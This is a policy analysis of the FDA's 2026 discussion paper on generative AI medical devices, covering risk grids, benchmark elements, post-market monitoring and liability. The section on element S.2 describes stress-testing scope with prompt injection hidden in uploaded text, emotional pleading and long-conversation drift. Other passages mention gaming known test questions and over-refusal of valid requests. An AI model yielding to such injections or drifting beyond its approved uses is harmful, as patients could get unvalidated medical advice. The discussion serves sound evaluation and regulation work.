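Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low on the grid, while advising how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, even though both only give information. Among actions taken without a doctor, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

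The herb app from the FDA's 2024 paper shows how a function can move along the axes. When the app reports a recorded interaction between St John's wort and an antidepressant, it gives non-directive information. If it tells the user to change antidepressants, it directs an action, and the possible harm is also greater because stopping an antidepressant suddenly can make someone ill. If it sent the new prescription to a pharmacy itself, it would be at the far end of the first axis.

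Adding "talk to your doctor" would not move the app back, because the FDA does not think it makes such advice less directive. Avoiding the word "should" would not help either, because an answer like "most people in your position switch to a different drug" is still a recommendation. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* concludes that a maker should check whether its product's outputs direct action, even if it markets the product as purely informational.

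The grid does not determine whether a function is a medical device, and Covington notes that its relationship to the three existing risk classes is unclear. The herb lookup might therefore have a place on the grid and still need no clearance.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but objects that they give makers and reviewers no consistent basis for placing a product. It wants objective criteria and worked examples. These are fair requests, since two reviewers could easily disagree about the sentence on what "most people" do. The Chamber also fears that if requirements jump at a boundary on the grid, makers will design products to avoid crossing it rather than to address the risk.

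The Chamber's argument about patients is less convincing. The FDA suggests that a function may carry more risk when its user is a patient, who often cannot check the output. The Chamber does not want regulators to presume this, and argues that they should look instead at whether there are adequate safeguards between the output and the decision, such as a qualified reviewer. A patient alone at home usually has no such reviewer, so the Chamber's test would often give the same result as the FDA's.

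### The ten elements

The FDA proposes ten elements for benchmarking. The maker would use those that suit its product's purpose and risk. The table paraphrases Innolitics' summary of the elements.

| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising and escalating emergencies | Speed in spotting danger as a case develops, false reassurance, sending too many or too few people for care |
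| S.2 Keeping to scope | Staying on task under pressure without refusing valid requests |
| S.3 Uncertainty and deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| E.2 Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, a full range of possible diagnoses, no premature conclusion |
| E.3 Numbers and measurements | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
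| E.4 Communication | Plain language, empathy, pressure on the user, encouragement to over-rely on the product |
| R.1 Reliability | Consistency when testers repeat, reword or reorder a question, or ask it late in a conversation |
| R.2 Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
| A.1 Acting safely (only for AI agents) | Safe plans, notice of tool errors, a human check before irreversible steps |

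Makers would set the scoring rules and pass marks before testing. The judges, whether human experts or language models, would have to be independent of both the maker and the developer of the model being tested.

Published test questions can end up in a model's training data, which makes its score on them meaningless. The FDA acknowledges this risk and asks whether outside organisations could hold secret test sets or run some of the tests. That seems particularly useful for S.2, because a maker that knows the boundary questions can block those exact questions and little else.

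### Element S.2: staying inside the task list

Element S.2, "scope maintenance and boundary adherence", would test whether a product keeps to its approved uses. According to Innolitics, testers would try to make it go beyond those uses. They might word a request to get around the limits, use prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the product reads, such as an uploaded letter), or try emotional manipulation, such as pleading. They would also hold long conversations to see whether the product drifts out of scope.

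Drift can happen without bad intent. Suppose a user asks the herb app whether St John's wort interacts with her antidepressant, then asks what kind of interaction it is. Both questions are on the list. She then mentions that she has taken both for a month and feels jittery, and asks whether the interaction is the cause, which is a request for a diagnosis. Finally, she asks whether to skip tonight's tablet. The app might refuse that question if it came first but answer it after three messages of helpful conversation about the same two products, and a test of single questions would miss this.

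Measuring refusals message by message can also make a product look safer than it is. If it refuses 99% of out-of-scope messages and its errors are independent, a user who sends ten of them has about a 10% chance of getting at least one answer. The errors may well not be independent, since one model in OffTopicEval refused far less often after its first lapse. Makers should report the share of whole conversations in which the product stayed within its list of tasks.

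Refusing valid requests also counts as a failure under S.2. Otherwise a product that refused everything could pass while giving patients none of the benefit that justified its approval. The FDA has proposed no pass marks for either kind of error. It will probably need one for each, since a combined score can hide a high rate of such refusals, as OffTopicEval's did.

S.2 can also conflict with S.1. If the jittery user adds that she is feverish and confused, she may be having a dangerous reaction to the combination. Diagnosing it is outside the app's scope, but under S.1, the app should recognise the danger and send her for urgent care. However, the FDA's example of action-directing information is directly urging a user to seek emergency care. A maker that adds this safeguard could therefore move its product to a riskier part of the grid. The agency could avoid penalising such makers by stating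 that a safety referral does not by itself change a product's position.

Testers also cannot mark S.2 unless they know which requests are out of scope, so the competence approach would still need a task list. Innolitics hopes for common exams that let reviewers compare products. These could work for clinical knowledge, but scope differs between products. A question about insulin doses is in scope for UpDoc but not for the herb app. Makers could therefore share methods of applying pressure, but each product would need its own questions about what is out of scope.

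### Five forms of clinical confirmation

Good benchmark results may not hold for real users, so the FDA describes five ways to confirm them, roughly in order of rigour. It does not expect a prospective study for every product. The FDA does not set out what each method could reveal about scope, so the last column below gives this report's own assessment.

| Method | What happens | What it could reveal about scope |
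|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The product processes stored inputs from real patients | Whether it recognises single out-of-scope requests |
| Shadow deployment | The product runs during real care, but its outputs stay hidden | The same, with current requests |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors play patients | Drift and pleading, because the actor can respond to the product |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the product's work on real cases | Subtle breaches, if the judges know the task list |
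| Prospective study | People use the product under observation, sometimes in a randomised trial | What users really ask, and what they do after a refusal |

The first two methods are weak tests of a chatbot. A patient's second message in a stored conversation was a reply to someone else's answer, so it may not make sense after the product's answer. In a shadow deployment, the user never sees the product's answer and so cannot react to it. For a product that holds conversations, testing S.2 properly seems to require at least actors.

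Many medical questions have no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the product with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician in practice. Neither comparison works well for judging scope. A competent doctor would answer the question about tonight's tablet, so judges comparing the herb app with that doctor might mark its correct refusal as a failure. WSGR reports that the agency also asks about comparing a product with the care patients would get without it, which might be none. That comparison could justify adding a task to the list, provided the maker then tests the product on it.

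### Testing again after a change

A generative product can change through a new model, prompt, filter or collection of documents. The FDA suggests that the maker could use the tests before sale as a baseline and rerun them after a change. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that a PCCP could cover some of these changes, although makers may be unable to specify them fully in advance. Retesting would suit UpDoc, whose plan doesn't mention replacing its language model.

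However, nothing prompts a retest if the foundation model's developer changes the model without notice. Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024 that makers rerun a performance test every night. That is easy to automate, but one night's results could be hard to interpret. With 200 out-of-scope conversations a night, a fall in the success rate from 99% to 97% would raise the expected number of failures from two to six, which could be mistaken for chance. Over a week, the expected number would rise from 14 to 42, which would be hard to miss. A contract that fixes the model version would be simpler where the developer offers one.

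The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale if the maker does more monitoring afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance as the users or the model change. Utah's staged release of Doctronic works on a similar principle.

Innolitics strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before sale measures one version on one group of patients, and that paying for it can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. It adds that monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The firm sells help with this kind of testing, so it would benefit from the change. Lenz doubts that the FDA will follow through. Existing guidance already lets data collected after sale fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to allow this.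 She also says the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers.

Random review is also a poor way to find rare breaches of scope. Suppose a product handles 100,000 conversations a month and gives unapproved treatment advice in one in 1,000. Clinicians who reviewed 500 random conversations would have only a 39% chance of seeing any of the 100 breaches. They would find many more by reviewing conversations that a filter had flagged as close to the boundary. The trade therefore seems reasonable where a wrong answer does limited harm and the maker actively searches for breaches. It is much harder to defend for insulin doses, because some patients would be harmed before monitoring detected a problem.

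### Confidential files from model developers

Device makers often know little about the model they build on. The FDA therefore suggests that a foundation model's developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential "master file". Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications, with the developer's permission. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to drugs in gel capsules. The capsule's manufacturer may not want to share its recipe with the drug company, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess the drug.

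A file could describe the model's structure, the origins of its training data, its known failures in health care, its safeguards and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Several device makers could rely on the same file. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

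The file's most useful contents for scope would be the model's refusal behaviour and the promise to announce updates, since a developer can change both without consulting the device maker. But because the file is secret, an FDA reviewer might learn that the model tends to give in after repeated pleading, while the company responsible for the product would not know to guard against it. A better design would let developers keep their methods confidential but require them to tell device makers about known failures.

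The FDA recognises that developers may also see little reason to take part. Innolitics thinks a file could help a developer win customers, which is plausible if several developers compete for medical business, but a developer whose model everyone already uses would gain less.

### Licensing AI, and whether it is a device at all

The FDA drew on earlier proposals to treat clinical AI more like a clinician. Innolitics reports that the discussion paper cites a 2026 article by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum*, a 2026 licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA*, and a 2025 article by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. DHInsights describes the resulting approach as exam-style testing, supervised pilots, periodic re-evaluation and a defined scope of practice.

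A licence would cover a field, defined by a scope of practice, whereas a clearance covers only the uses it names. A licensed diabetes product might be allowed to answer a question about painkillers and insulin, which UpDoc's clearance does not cover. The product would also have to keep passing assessments, and a board could suspend its licence.

However, a licence is only part of what keeps doctors within their competence. A US medical licence generally permits any kind of medicine. Hospitals, insurers and professional training keep a dermatologist from performing brain surgery, as does the risk of losing a career. An AI model faces no personal risk, so the pressure would have to fall on the company that sells it. Without these other restraints, a licence would be a very broad permission. Suspending a model's licence would also be harder than suspending a doctor's, because it could at once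 cut off every patient who relied on the model.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, rejects the idea of an AI physician in *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. Its *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. Doctors have a financial interest in this distinction, but it also keeps a responsible human in charge of medical decisions.

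Others question the FDA's role for nearly the opposite reason. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reported that some legal experts have concerns about the agency's authority over products that can do a doctor's work. The best version of this argument, which resembles Doctronic's position in Utah, is that software that questions a patient, weighs the options and prescribes a drug is practising medicine, so calling it a device puts it under the wrong regulator. The FDA makes this argument easier to state by comparing such software to a clinician.

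But as with Doctronic, software can do a doctor's work and still meet the federal definition of a device. Classing it as a device is also more practical, because the FDA can test a model once, whereas 50 state boards would each have to test it or trust one another's tests. The two systems could still work together, with the FDA deciding whether the product is safe for its stated uses and each state deciding whether it may act there without a doctor.

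### Does a sample justify approval for untested tasks?

Every approval relies partly on sampling. Aidoc tested 280 scans per finding, and the FDA accepted the results as evidence of how the product would perform on all future scans. If testers draw cases at random from those a product will be used on, the results are good evidence of its average performance on the rest.

Supporters of broad testing could extend this from cases to tasks. If a product could perform 1,000 medical tasks and passed all 50 that testers chose at random, they could be 95% confident that it would pass at least 94% of the 1,000. Nobody will run 1,000 separate validation studies, and patients already take these questions to general chatbots that no regulator has tested, so evidence about a broad sample would be a large improvement.

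But the model could still fail up to about 60 of the 1,000 tasks, and nobody would know which. The calculation also needs a complete list of tasks to sample from, and no such list exists for a foundation model. Without one, testers have to assume that skill at one task predicts skill at another. This is fairly safe for doctors because they share the same training, but less safe for AI models, whose scores on general benchmarks are often only weakly related to how well they do a particular job, as Wang and colleagues argue.

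The Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" for a similar reason. It wants makers to test a device on the defined tasks it should perform and report where it is unreliable, without implying that it has general, human-like competence. Yet the Chamber's example tasks include gathering information from a patient, forming an assessment and recognising when to escalate, which closely resemble the FDA's elements. The two sides might run much the same tests and disagree mainly about what a pass permits.

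A broad sample of test cases can justify approving a product for untested cases in the field the sample covers, but not for a different field, however high the score. If a product does well on hundreds of varied questions about diabetes drugs, there is some reason to trust its answer to the next such question, but not its answer to a question about chest pain. The FDA's proposal is compatible with this limit because it ties the tests to the product's intended use.

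A maker that wants a broader approval could check the assumption by setting aside ten tasks, predicting the product's scores on them from its scores on the others, and then running the tests. Accurate predictions would support a claim about further tasks of the same kind. If the product unexpectedly failed a dangerous task, the maker would have a strong reason to keep testing tasks one by one.

### Who should answer for the product?

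The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the advice varied widely. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

Provider groups focused on responsibility. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want technology companies to answer for the products' safety and performance because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The argument is strong on scope, since a doctor sees only a few of a product's answers, while the maker can test thousands and read the logs. It is weaker when the fault lies in a foundation model that the maker licenses from another developer, unless that developer has to share what it knows.

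The AMA also published a legal liability framework in late October, separately from the FDA's consultation. It divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems, and criticises contract terms that shift a vendor's costs to its customers, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Dividing responsibility makes sense for breaches of scope, because each party controls something different. A developer can weaken a model's refusals with an update, a hospital can give a product to the wrong patients, and a doctor can act on an answer that the product labelled as unvalidated.

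Comments on change will probably divide as they did when the FDA asked earlier how to monitor AI devices in use. Healthcare Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring. Device companies preferred the existing rules to new requirements. That position is hard to reconcile with the trade Innolitics wants, because the FDA would have little reason to accept weaker evidence before sale if companies also resisted new duties afterwards.
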